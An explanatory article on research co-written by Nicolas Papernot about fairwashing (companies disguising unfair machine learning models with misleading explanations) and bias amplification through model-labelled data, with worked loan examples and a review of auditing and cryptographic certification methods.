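# Nicolas Papernot on fairwashing and bias amplification through synthetic data

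## What are the two papers about, and what does a reader need to know first?

Fairwashing means making an unfair machine learning model look fair. Bias amplification through synthetic data happens when later models learn from an unfair model's output and become more unfair themselves. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote a paper on fairwashing in 2022 and one on bias amplification in 2024. In both cases, somebody checks a model and gets a misleadingly reassuring number.

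Both papers can be illustrated by a bank whose complicated loan model refuses women more often than men with similar finances. Some customers complain to an auditor, who orders the bank to explain its decisions. The bank keeps the model secret and instead hands over a short list of rules. The rules mention only things like income and debt, give the same answer as the model for nearly every complainant, and refuse women about as often as men. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) studied whether the auditor can tell such a list from an honest explanation. They call this kind of deception, known as fairwashing, a "second-order failure" because the audit meant to catch unfairness itself fails.

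The second problem can arise without dishonesty. Suppose the bank replaces its model every year and, because labelling records by hand costs money, uses last year's model to label this year's training data. If last year's model was a little too harsh on women, the new model is trained to treat those mistakes as correct answers. It learns them, adds some of its own, and passes both on when it labels the next year's data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built chains of models like this and measured what happened to accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities. They compare the process to redlining. In the 1930s, maps drawn for a US federal housing agency marked neighbourhoods with Black or Jewish residents as hazardous for lending, and banks and government probably used the maps to decide where loans went. Segregation and low Black home ownership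 followed, and these then influenced later lending decisions.

### Papernot and the co-authors

Papernot led neither paper, so the findings should be credited to the groups that wrote them. Ali Shahin Shamsabadi, Mohammad Yaghini and Natalie Dullerud led the 2022 paper as equal contributors. Papernot is listed last of eight, the position that usually goes to the head of the research group. Sierra Wyllie, listed fourth on that paper, is first and corresponding author of the 2024 one. Only Wyllie and Papernot worked on both.

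According to the website of Papernot's CleverHans Lab, Papernot is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, computer science, and law. Papernot also belongs to the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Papernot holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Papernot's visiting chair at Inria, the French national computing institute, runs from 2025 to 2027.

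Papernot has made few personal remarks on fairwashing. The most direct is in a 2022 University of Toronto Engineering News article, *Sloan Fellowship powers professor's research into trustworthy AI*, where Papernot said that an institution under suspicion can retrain its model after the fact to conceal its unfairness. The method in the 2022 paper is slightly different, because the bank leaves the model alone and doctors the explanation. Papernot proposed logging the model's training at various stages and protecting the log with ordinary cryptographic techniques so that nobody could alter it later, "say, if they're being sued". A government body or other third party would probably have to act as intermediary.

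In a later interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Papernot compared the danger to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars cut their emissions during tests and raised them again afterwards. Companies and regulators test models with different procedures and data, and a malicious company can exploit the discrepancy. An honest company can also suffer from it when the regulator cannot confirm a claim the company made in good faith. Papernot is dissatisfied both with trusting the developer and with leaving everything to an agency, which would need expertise in every field that uses AI. The proposed alternative is to make developers produce cryptographic certificates of good behaviour, for instance about how they dealt with bias in a dataset. Papernot argued similarly in a talk about deleting people's data from trained models. Because a company can plausibly deny having skipped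 a deletion, the learning algorithm and the cryptography that verifies it must be designed together.

In August 2023, about half a year before the second paper, Papernot thought that chatbots still had enough human-written data to learn from, but that early symptoms of training on model output, including amplified bias against marginalized populations, "might not be that far off", in the words of University of Toronto News' *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to 'model collapse,' researchers warn* (2023). Model collapse is the gradual loss of rare cases, and then of most of the original information, over generations of models that learn from one another. In the same article, Papernot compared it to a photocopy of a photocopy. The amplified bias was still a forecast then, and the 2024 paper later quantified it.

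### Black boxes, surrogates and fidelity

A black-box model makes decisions that people can see, but its inner workings are secret, too complicated to follow, or both. The usual way to explain one is to build a surrogate model, called an "interpretable model" in the 2022 paper. The company collects the black-box model's decisions for a set of people and fits a readable model to those decisions. The readable model could be a small decision tree, a list of if-then rules, or a logistic regression, which gives each feature a visible weight.

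Fidelity measures how well the imitation works. For N people, with B(x) the black-box model's decision about person x and I(x) the surrogate's,

fidelity = (number of people for whom I(x) = B(x)) / N.

The auditor computes it on the suing set, meaning the records of the people who demand an explanation, together with the decisions they received.

For fairness, the 2022 paper uses the demographic parity gap. This is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the positive decision:

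gap = P(approved | group 0) − P(approved | group 1).

Suppose 100 men (group 0) and 100 women (group 1) apply for a loan, and the black-box model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The gap in approval rates is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The bank then builds a surrogate that refuses 8 of the 60 approved men and approves 8 of the 60 refused women. Its approval rates are 52% and 48%, so its gap is 0.04. It still agrees with the black-box model on 184 of the 200 people, a fidelity of 92%.

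An auditor who looked only at fidelity would probably be satisfied with that. With ten changes in each group instead of eight, the gap disappears and fidelity is still 90%. The bank loses less fidelity when one group is small. If women were 100 of 1,000 applicants, the bank could close the whole gap by having the surrogate approve 20 more of them, and fidelity would be 98%. Real surrogates do worse than this arithmetic suggests, because a handful of rules can't pick out exactly the right 20 people. Still, a surrogate can easily have high overall fidelity while greatly misrepresenting how the bank treats one group.

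Two more rates show where the lie sits. Both need a reference, something that counts as the right answer. The true-positive rate is the share of people with a "yes" in the reference who also get a "yes" from the model under test. The false-positive rate is the share of people with a "no" in the reference who get a "yes" anyway. Shamsabadi and colleagues take the black-box model's decisions as the reference, because they want to know how well the surrogate imitates it. In the loan example:

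| | Men (group 0) | Women (group 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model approves | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Surrogate approves | 52 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Surrogate's true-positive rate | 52/60 = 0.87 | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| Surrogate's false-positive rate | 0/40 = 0 | 8/60 = 0.13 |

The surrogate errs against men and in favour of women, which is how it hides a model that does the opposite.

### Which measure of fairness

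Wyllie and co-authors mostly use the labels in the original dataset as their reference. Such labels can be used to compute the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between the two groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. A value of zero means that the model makes each type of error at the same rate in both groups.

This measure can contradict demographic parity. If a bank knew for certain which applicants would repay, 60 of the men and 40 of the women, and approved exactly those people, it would make no errors. The equalized odds difference would be zero, but the demographic parity gap would be 0.20. If the bank had to approve 50 of each instead, the gap would disappear, but it would refuse 10 men who would have repaid and lend to 10 women who would default, raising the equalized odds difference to 0.17. Which result is fairer depends on what one thinks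 about the reasons for the different repayment rates, and no formula can settle that. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that earlier work proved that many fairness measures cannot hold together in some situations, so the choice of measure depends on context.

Their own choice of demographic parity is largely practical, because it needs only the decisions and each person's group. Equalized odds also needs true labels, which an auditor in a case like the bank's doesn't have, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The only labels available are the bank's own decisions, and the authors call it "paradoxical" to treat those as the truth when they are suspected of being unfair. Any model measured against its own decisions has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 in every group, so its equalized odds difference is zero however badly it discriminates.

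A demographic parity gap doesn't by itself prove discrimination, as the bank with perfect foresight shows, so an honest bank could reasonably object to being judged on that number alone. This drawback matters less for the study of fairwashing, where the question is whether the surrogate has the same gap as the black-box model, whatever caused it.

The second paper has the same problem with labels. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each model against labels from the model before it, fairness looked nearly perfect because both models had inherited the same mistakes. They also warn that a model can meet any of these measures and still be unfair. For example, the formulas treat a mistake as equally harmful to everyone, but a refused loan can hurt one family far more than another.

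### Where fairwashing came from

In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the term for "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They saw a loophole in European data protection law, which asks for explanations of important automated decisions but doesn't define a valid explanation, so a company can choose a flattering one.

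To show that this works they wrote LaundryML, a program that does the shopping. It labels the suing set with the black-box model's decisions and then searches for rule lists that keep this score low:

(1 − β) × disagreement with the black-box model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Raising β makes the list look fairer but somewhat less faithful to the black-box model, and λ keeps the list short enough to read. The program returns 50 candidates per setting, and the company picks the one it likes. On US census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000, the black-box model had a gap between men and women of 0.13. The best washed rule list had a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 0.908. On records of criminal offenders in Florida, the gap by race fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 0.748. An explanation that gets the model's decision wrong for about one person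 in four is a poor one, and an alert auditor might well reject it.

Explaining one decision at a time was easier. The authors took 2,634 women from the census data who had received the unfavourable prediction from the model and whose most similar neighbours showed a gap above 0.05. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same unfavourable prediction and showed no gap among those neighbours.

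Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested whether an auditor could catch the company by bringing in a second group of people it had not seen. This mostly failed across four datasets and four kinds of black-box model. The 2019 paper had given some reason to think it might work, because fidelity tended to be slightly lower on people outside the suing set, as if the company had tailored the explanation to the complainants. In the 2021 tests, washed surrogates did about as well on new people as on the suing set. They also transferred to other models. On the census data, a surrogate made to explain a neural network agreed with it on 95% of people and with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. So a company could update its model and keep using the old explanation.

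Washed logistic regressions showed less than half the black-box model's unfairness while fidelity stayed above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on the Florida records and 90% on credit card data. The credit card figure means little, since the models there started with a demographic parity gap of only 0.02 or 0.03. The Florida figure is more worrying, because those gaps were about 0.25. The suing sets and the new people were both drawn at random from each dataset, whereas real complainants are mostly people who were turned down. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an explanation fitted to real complainants would hold up as well for everybody else.

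The 2021 results do rule out a detector that relies on overall fidelity or on changes in it. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues suggested looking at particular subgroups, where fidelity might be low even when overall fidelity is high. Aïvodji and Sébastien Gambs, who had worked on both earlier papers, then joined Papernot's group for the 2022 paper. Its detector, FRAUD-Detect, compares the surrogate's errors in one group with its errors in the other.

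## Can an auditor tell that an explanation hides an unfair model?

An auditor can tell that a surrogate makes different mistakes about men than about women, which is often a good reason to distrust the surrogate. It is much harder to prove that the bank arranged those mistakes on purpose, and the 2022 detector doesn't really prove it.

In the audit that Shamsabadi and colleagues describe, the customers first send the auditor the suing set, and the auditor then demands a surrogate from the bank. The auditor can run the surrogate on any record but can never query the black-box model. The customers' copies of the decisions are useful because the bank can't change them afterwards. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that an auditor whose only source is an interface the company controls cannot detect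 any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold.

A surrogate can look fairer than the black-box model by accident or by design. An honest bank searches for the surrogate with the highest fidelity, but the result is imperfect and may show a smaller gap than the black-box model. A dishonest bank searches for the highest fidelity only among surrogates whose gap stays below a limit the bank chooses. In both cases, Shamsabadi and colleagues call the black-box model's gap minus the surrogate's gap the "fairwashing violation". A plainer name for it is the "hidden gap".

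### How much an honest surrogate hides

Let p be the share of a group that the black-box model approves, and let T and F be the surrogate's true-positive and false-positive rates, measured against the black-box model. The surrogate then approves this share of the group:

p × T + (1 − p) × F.

If T and F are the same for men and women, subtracting the women's share from the men's gives

surrogate gap = black-box gap × (T − F),

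hidden gap = black-box gap × (1 + F − T).

In the loan example, the black-box model approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An honest surrogate with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 in both groups wrongly refuses 6 of the approved men and wrongly approves 4 of the refused men, so it approves 58 men. It wrongly refuses 4 of the approved women and wrongly approves 6 of the refused women, so it approves 42 women. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16 without anyone intending it. Evenly spread mistakes move both approval rates towards 50%, because the favoured group has more approvals to lose and the other group has more refusals to reverse.

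This is the core of the paper's Theorem 1. Under equal rates, the hidden gap is zero only if T = 1 and F = 0, which means the explanation copies the black-box model perfectly. A handful of readable rules will rarely achieve that. The paper concludes that when the black-box model is unfair, "completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible".

That conclusion is too strong, because the argument only covers surrogates with equal rates in both groups, and a surrogate need not have them. Suppose T is 0.9 for everyone, but F is 0.15 for men and about 0.067 for women. The surrogate now wrongly refuses 6 men and wrongly approves 6 others. For women, both numbers are 4. The surrogate therefore approves 60 men and 40 women and shows the full gap of 0.20, although it still disagrees with the black-box model about 20 of the 200 people, as many as before.

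Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved the general rule in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. Each person scores +1 if the surrogate approves them but the black-box model refused them, −1 if the surrogate refuses them but the model approved them, and 0 if the two agree. The surrogate's gap between groups differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' average scores. In the first example the averages are −0.02 for men and +0.02 for women, which accounts for the missing 0.04. In the second, both averages are zero.

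A bank that chose its surrogate only for fidelity would match the model's gap exactly only by luck. But it could also look for the most faithful surrogate whose gap equals the model's, and an auditor could ask for that. So Theorem 1 gives a good reason to expect ordinary surrogates to look fairer than the unfair models they explain, but it doesn't prove that they must. The experiments in the 2022 paper fit this weaker reading, since the honest surrogates were usually, though not always, fairer than the models they explained. The paper's tentative explanation is that the surrogates are too small to capture everything the larger models do.

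### How FRAUD-Detect works

The same algebra makes life difficult for a dishonest bank. With equal rates in both groups, the surrogate's gap can only be zero if T = F. Such a surrogate approves people the model refused just as often as people it approved, so it explains nothing. To hide the whole gap behind a usable surrogate, the bank has to make the error rates differ between the groups. With 0 for men and 1 for women, the full formula is

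hidden gap = black-box gap × (1 + F₁ − T₁) + (F₁ − F₀) × (share of men refused) + (T₁ − T₀) × (share of men approved).

For example, a fairwashed surrogate could have T = 0.8 and F = 0.05 for men, and T = 0.95 and F = 0.2 for women. It would approve 50 people in each group. The three terms are then 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09. They add up to the full 0.20, and three quarters of that comes from treating the groups differently. The surrogate's fidelity is 0.86, compared with 0.90 for the honest surrogate.

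FRAUD-Detect looks at the differences between the groups. The auditor runs the surrogate on everybody in the suing set and compares its answers with the decisions the customers received. For each group this gives a confusion matrix of four rates: the true-positive rate T, the false-positive rate F, the true-negative rate 1 − F and the false-negative rate 1 − T. The auditor then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a for the men's rates and b for the women's, it is the sum of a × ln(a/b) over the four rates:

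0.80 ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.23.

If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the bank has fairwashed its model. (Some software first rescales each set of four rates to add up to 1, which halves the result, so the 0.23 is only comparable with numbers computed in the same way.)

The table puts this surrogate next to the two from before, and adds one that exaggerates the bank's unfairness.

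| Surrogate | Men: T, F | Women: T, F | Surrogate gap (true gap 0.20) | Fidelity | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Errors cancel within each group | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Fairwashed | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.20 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Exaggerated | 0.95, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The detector easily separates the fairwashed surrogate from the first two. But the surrogate that hides 0.04 gets a perfect score, the one that hides nothing gets a slightly worse score, and the one that makes the bank look worse scores as badly as the fairwashed one. The divergence measures how differently the surrogate errs in the two groups, but not which group benefits. Shamsabadi and colleagues rule out the last case by assuming that no company would hand over a surrogate that makes it look worse.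 That is reasonable for a dishonest company, but less so for an honest one with a poor surrogate.

This also makes the threshold hard to choose. The paper recommends setting it just above the unavoidable part of the hidden gap, so that the audit flags only deliberate manipulation. But the hidden gap is a difference in approval rates and the score is a divergence, so a threshold for the score can't be read directly from the gap. In the first row, the unavoidable part of the gap is 0.04 while the score is 0.

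The divergence can also become infinite, because the formula divides by zero if the surrogate makes no mistakes of one kind about women but some about men. This happened in some runs with heavy fairwashing, but an honest surrogate could also cause it when a group is small, for example if only a few women had complained.

### What the experiments found

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector on three datasets. COMPAS contains records of 6,167 offenders in Florida. The task is to predict whether an offender will reoffend within two years, and the sensitive attribute is race. Adult Income is the US census data from the earlier fairwashing papers, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Bank Marketing covers 41,188 customers of a Portuguese bank and whether they took up a term deposit. Its sensitive attribute is whether a customer is aged 30 to 60. The black-box models were neural networks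 and three methods that combine many simple models (AdaBoost, random forests and gradient-boosted trees). The surrogates were decision trees and logistic regressions.

Each run split the data at random, with 67% for training the black-box model, 16.5% for the suing set and 16.5% for testing. The researchers labelled the suing set with the black-box model's decisions, trained the surrogates on it, and lowered the permitted gap step by step. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

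As the permitted gap fell, the divergence generally rose. On COMPAS, a decision tree explaining a random forest had four times the divergence when it showed half the gap. In some cases, honest and fairwashed surrogates differed by more than 0.6. This is decent evidence that fairwashing shows up in the group error rates.

An auditor needs more than an upward trend, though. The auditor sees one surrogate and has to decide whether its score is too high. The authors also calculated average divergences at 5% and 50% fairwashing, apparently meaning the share of the gap that the surrogate removes. A selection, with the spread between runs:

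| Dataset | Black-box model | Surrogate | 5% fairwashing | 50% fairwashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | AdaBoost | Decision tree | 0.105 ± 0.035 | 0.206 ± 0.078 |
| COMPAS | AdaBoost | Logistic regression | 0.101 ± 0.029 | 0.164 ± 0.075 |
| Adult Income | Neural network | Logistic regression | 0.128 ± 0.017 | 0.213 ± 0.048 |
| Adult Income | AdaBoost | Decision tree | 0.128 ± 0.067 | 0.148 ± 0.086 |
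| Bank Marketing | AdaBoost | Decision tree | 0.035 ± 0.022 | 0.034 ± 0.025 |

The detector does best in the third row, where the two averages are far apart and results vary fairly little between runs. In the fourth row, the spread across runs is several times larger than the difference between the averages. On Bank Marketing, the two levels are indistinguishable, and the detector does little better on the other models there. Those black-box models had gaps of only 0.07 to 0.10, so there was less unfairness to hide.

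No single threshold would work for all three datasets. A threshold of 0.1 would catch almost nothing on Bank Marketing and would flag most of the barely washed surrogates on Adult Income. An auditor would have to calibrate the threshold for each case, presumably by building honest surrogates for a comparable model, but the auditor doesn't have the bank's own model.

### A bank that knows about the test

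The authors also asked how much unfairness a bank could hide if it knew about FRAUD-Detect and designed its surrogate to stay under the threshold. For each of six thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2, they searched for the high-fidelity logistic regression with the smallest gap.

On COMPAS, with an AdaBoost model whose gap was 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 was useless because the bank could pass with a surrogate that showed no gap at all. At 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107. The paper presents this as robustness, and the stricter threshold does restrict the bank, but a bank that passes can still hide half of its model's unfairness.

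The stricter threshold would also raise many false alarms. For the same black-box model and type of surrogate, the average divergence at 5% fairwashing was already 0.101. A threshold of 0.1 would flag roughly half of these surrogates, although they hide very little and an honest surrogate can easily lose 5% of the gap by accident. A threshold of 0.2 would raise few such false alarms, but it would miss the average surrogate at 50% fairwashing, which has a divergence of 0.164. Neither threshold looks reliable enough to support an accusation of fraud.

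The paper claims in general that a bank evading the detector can only reach gaps above 10%. This can't apply to Bank Marketing, where the black-box models' own gaps were about 7% to 10%. On Adult Income, the search didn't find the true minimum, so a cleverer bank might get below the gaps reported there. The authors attribute this failure to the form of the divergence constraint and planned to replace that constraint with a simpler one.

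### Why not compare the gaps directly?

FRAUD-Detect requires the auditor to know the bank's decision on each customer and the group each customer belongs to. With that information, the auditor can compute the black-box model's gap on the suing set directly, without any surrogate. If the bank approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and its surrogate approves 50% of each, the auditor will find a 20-point gap that the surrogate doesn't show.

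Shamsabadi and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a difference between the gaps cannot reveal fairwashing, because innocent design choices can produce one too. That is true, but their own detector, FRAUD-Detect, has the same weakness. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fidelity of surrogates that nobody had manipulated, using data from finance, healthcare, law school admissions and criminal justice. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Training methods designed to even out fidelity reduced the differences but didn't remove them. An honest bank's surrogate can therefore have unequal error rates, which FRAUD-Detect would treat as evidence of fairwashing.

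If the auditor wants to know whether the bank treats men and women differently, the direct comparison is better. It is simpler, needs no threshold on a divergence, and shows which group benefits. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) provide further support in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks as auditors and found that a model's outputs alone were enough to estimate its demographic parity gap, given many queries and a large enough auditor network, and that seeing inside the model added little.

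FRAUD-Detect is more useful for judging the explanation itself. Suppose the auditor already knows about the 20-point gap and the bank says that income and debt account for it. The auditor needs to know whether the bank's rules describe its decisions about women as accurately as its decisions about men. The error rates for each group show this, and also where the rules fail, for instance by approving 12 of the 60 women whom the bank refused. A table of the rates would be clearer than a single divergence.

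Both methods also depend on who complains. If all the complainants had been refused, the black-box model's approval rate in the suing set would be zero for both men and women, so there would be no gap between them. The surrogate's true-positive rate would be undefined because the set would contain no approved customers. An auditor would have to recruit approved customers as well.

### How researchers described the result in 2026

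*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, misleadingly lists the 2022 paper under "Detection impossibility". Theorem 1 of that paper concerns whether fairwashing can be avoided, and its second half states that the group error rates are sufficient to detect it. The survey also groups the paper with work on feature importance scores, which rate how much each input contributed to a decision, but the paper studies surrogate models.

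Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that no explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify fairness, because a company can show the auditor one model and use another on its customers. The 2022 scenario partly avoids this problem, since the customers received their decisions before the audit began, but the auditor still learns nothing certain about anyone other than those customers.

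Goyal and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the paper and cite it among methods for detecting manipulation. In their own test of manipulation, the company answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the model's internals helped most. Their auditor lacked the independent record of the true decisions that the suing set supplies.

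Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give the most balanced description in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They write that large differences in fidelity between groups "can suggest fairwashing", which is about as much as the experiments support. They add that some divergence is inevitable with an imperfect surrogate and that fairwashing cannot be eliminated in general. The first two surrogates in the loan example show that these last two claims go a little too far.

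Hinns and colleagues studied explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". Many such explanations can be true of the same refusal, so a bank can pick one that leaves out gender. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure often couldn't tell a cherry-picked explanation from an ordinary one, because the ordinary ones varied so much. The researchers therefore have more faith in standard, reproducible procedures that limit a company's choice of explanations than in catching manipulation afterwards.

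## How can a developer's claim of fairness be checked without trusting the developer?

Because manipulation is hard to catch afterwards, researchers have also looked for audits that leave a developer less room for it. This is difficult because the developer often controls most of the evidence. A bank, for example, may know the test data in advance, builds the interface that the auditor queries, and can secretly switch to a different model after passing the audit.

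Some laws already require checks of this kind. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly independent audit. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses but mostly lets providers assess their own compliance. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that, in practice, platforms answer EU auditors through special interfaces that the platforms themselves run.

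An auditor can either demand a cryptographic proof from the company or use information that the company doesn't control.

### Proving fair training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her colour-blind friend Ben, and she wants to convince him that they differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

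Proofs about machine learning models use mathematics instead of balls, but they meet the same standard. An honest company can always convince the auditor, a dishonest one almost never can, and the auditor learns only that the statement is true. The proofs usually come with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank hands over a string of characters computed from its model. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank can't later pretend that the string belongs to a different model.

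In *Confidential-PROFITT*, Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues (2023) used such proofs to certify the fairness of decision trees. Five of the paper's eight authors, including Papernot, had also worked on the 2022 fairwashing paper. The group proposed certifying the training rather than testing the finished model, because test results may depend heavily on the test cases and the company may have to show the auditor its model or its data.

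A decision tree sorts applicants using a series of questions, such as whether their income exceeds a certain amount. An ordinary training program picks the question that best separates the people who repaid from those who didn't. It measures this by information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about repayment, in bits. The fair version also measures how much the answer reveals about the sensitive attribute and limits that amount for every question in the tree.

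Suppose 100 men and 100 women reach the same point in the tree. One question would send 80 men and 20 women to the left and everyone else to the right, for an information gain about gender of 0.28 bits. Another would send 60 men and 40 women to the left, for a gain of only 0.03 bits. A limit of 0.1 bits would rule out the first question and allow the second. But if the second question alone decided who got a loan, approval rates for men and women would still differ by 20 percentage points, so the limit has to be quite strict to be useful. In experiments, limiting the gain made the finished trees less unfair. It can also reduce accuracy, because a question about income may both predict repayment well and reveal gender.

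The survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that the bank proves the finished tree is a valid and fair result for its training data, without having to prove every step of the training. The auditor sees neither the tree nor the data. The method works for demographic parity and equalized odds, and was tested on COMPAS, Adult Income, and datasets on credit defaults and on crime in US communities. Certifying a tree took less than two minutes. The method also extends to random forests, which combine many trees and use randomness in training. For these, a secure coin-flipping procedure comes before the training.

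### What a proof about training leaves out

The certificate is weak evidence of fairness if the training data doesn't resemble the bank's real customers. In *OATH* (2024), Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi objected that a dishonest company could construct a dataset on which its model is fair, even though the model is unfair to real clients. They also pointed out that a company could pass the audit with one model and use another on its customers. To rule this out, Confidential-PROFITT would need a further proof with every decision, showing that the certified tree produced it. These objections were partly self-criticism, since Shamsabadi had led the work on Confidential-PROFITT.

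Papernot later co-wrote a stronger version of the objection. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published certification schemes and found six, including Confidential-PROFITT, at least partially vulnerable to forged training data. In one experiment on accuracy, a model passed with over 99% on the audit data but got less than 30% right on fresh data from the same distribution. The company had trained the model on the data it committed to, and the cryptographic proof was valid, but the company had chosen that data to suit the audit.

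Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not reliably expose the forgery. Luck and colleagues instead propose testing the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the bank would have to commit to its model before seeing the test cases. A public benchmark would therefore be a poor choice, as would a test set from an earlier audit if the bank had learned much of its contents.

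The same review found two fairness schemes that resist forged data, FairProof and OATH. Both check fairness on the cases the model handles after training. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a personal certificate with the decision. The bank commits to a single model for everybody, and the certificate states how far the customer's other details could change, alongside any change of gender or race, without changing the decision. A larger number means a stronger guarantee. The system reports a cautious estimate because proving the exact value would take too much computation.

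This guarantee applies to individuals, so a large gap between groups can remain. A model that ignores gender may still refuse far more women if women in the data have lower incomes. The number also depends on how close the customer was to the cut-off. Someone who barely qualified gets a weak certificate even from a model that ignores gender, because a small change in income would have changed the decision.

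OATH certifies the gap between groups. The bank adjusts its model until the gap on its own private data is below a public limit, then commits to the model and proves that the model meets the limit. It then serves customers, who give the auditor commitments to their queries so that the bank can't alter the records. Later, the bank must prove that the gap among these customers is also below the limit and that it used the committed model. The auditor verifies only a sample of the decisions.

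A random sample can be enough to catch a false claim. To hide a 20-point gap between two groups of equal size, the bank has to falsify at least 10% of its decisions. The chance that 50 random checks miss all of them is roughly 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and is nearly the same whether the bank has ten thousand customers or a million. Smaller lies take more checks to catch. To hide a 2-point gap, the bank has to falsify only 1% of its decisions, and the auditor would need more than 500 checks to be equally certain of finding one.

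The sampling also makes OATH much faster for customers. Yadav and colleagues reported that FairProof took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce one certificate on a German credit dataset. Franzese and colleagues put the customer's wait under FairProof at about four minutes for a neural network with 130 parameters, compared with 0.23 seconds under OATH. OATH's later audit takes about 0.006 seconds per query for a network of that size and 9.7 seconds per query for one with 42.5 million parameters. Proofs for other common models have become practical too. In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) reported that a fairness proof for a model of 100 small trees, on a dataset of 10,000 records, took 42 seconds to produce and 2 seconds to verify.

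The published version of OATH is *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025). "Online" means that the certificate covers data that arrives while the model is in use. Papernot is not among the paper's four authors, although the affiliations it lists for the lead author are the same as his.

### Auditing from the outside

Many companies will not volunteer for any of this. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes cryptographic methods as more intrusive and technically restrictive than ordinary audits, and as not yet adopted by anyone. The paper examines what an auditor can do with only a set of cases whose correct answers the auditor knows.

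The auditor sends these cases to the company and checks both the gap between groups and the number of errors. A company that changes its answers to close the gap will usually get more cases wrong, so an unusually high error rate is suspicious. The correct answers have to stay secret, because a company that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can choose a set that is both plausible and fair.

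The researchers tried this on photographs of celebrities and on US census data about employment. Depending on the task, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points if nobody checked its model's errors. They then let the auditor check the errors and raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. The gap the company could hide shrank to zero for smile recognition, because good models make few mistakes on that task and the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. In the other three tests, some unfairness remained undetectable even with 5,000 queries.

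The paper assumes that an honest company's model always falls within the auditor's expectations. That assumption can fail if the known answers themselves favour men. A bank that has honestly corrected its model will then disagree with those answers more often, and the auditor could mistake the correction for a lie. In lending, the auditor would also lack correct answers for refused applicants.

An auditor who compares two sources doesn't need to know the correct answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, who proved that an auditor can't detect manipulation through a single company-controlled interface, also worked out how a second source helps. The auditor collects decisions that ordinary users received and compares them with what the audit interface returns for the same cases. Researchers made a comparison like this during the 2024 European elections and found significant discrepancies between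 TikTok's official data interface and its public one.

The two sources rarely match perfectly. In a hiring audit, the official interface may have a field for gender while the public one accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names. The researchers used a rule that was right for 94.2% of names. With 127 comparisons, wrong guesses alone would produce about 7 mismatches, and the auditor should accuse the company only if there are clearly more than that.

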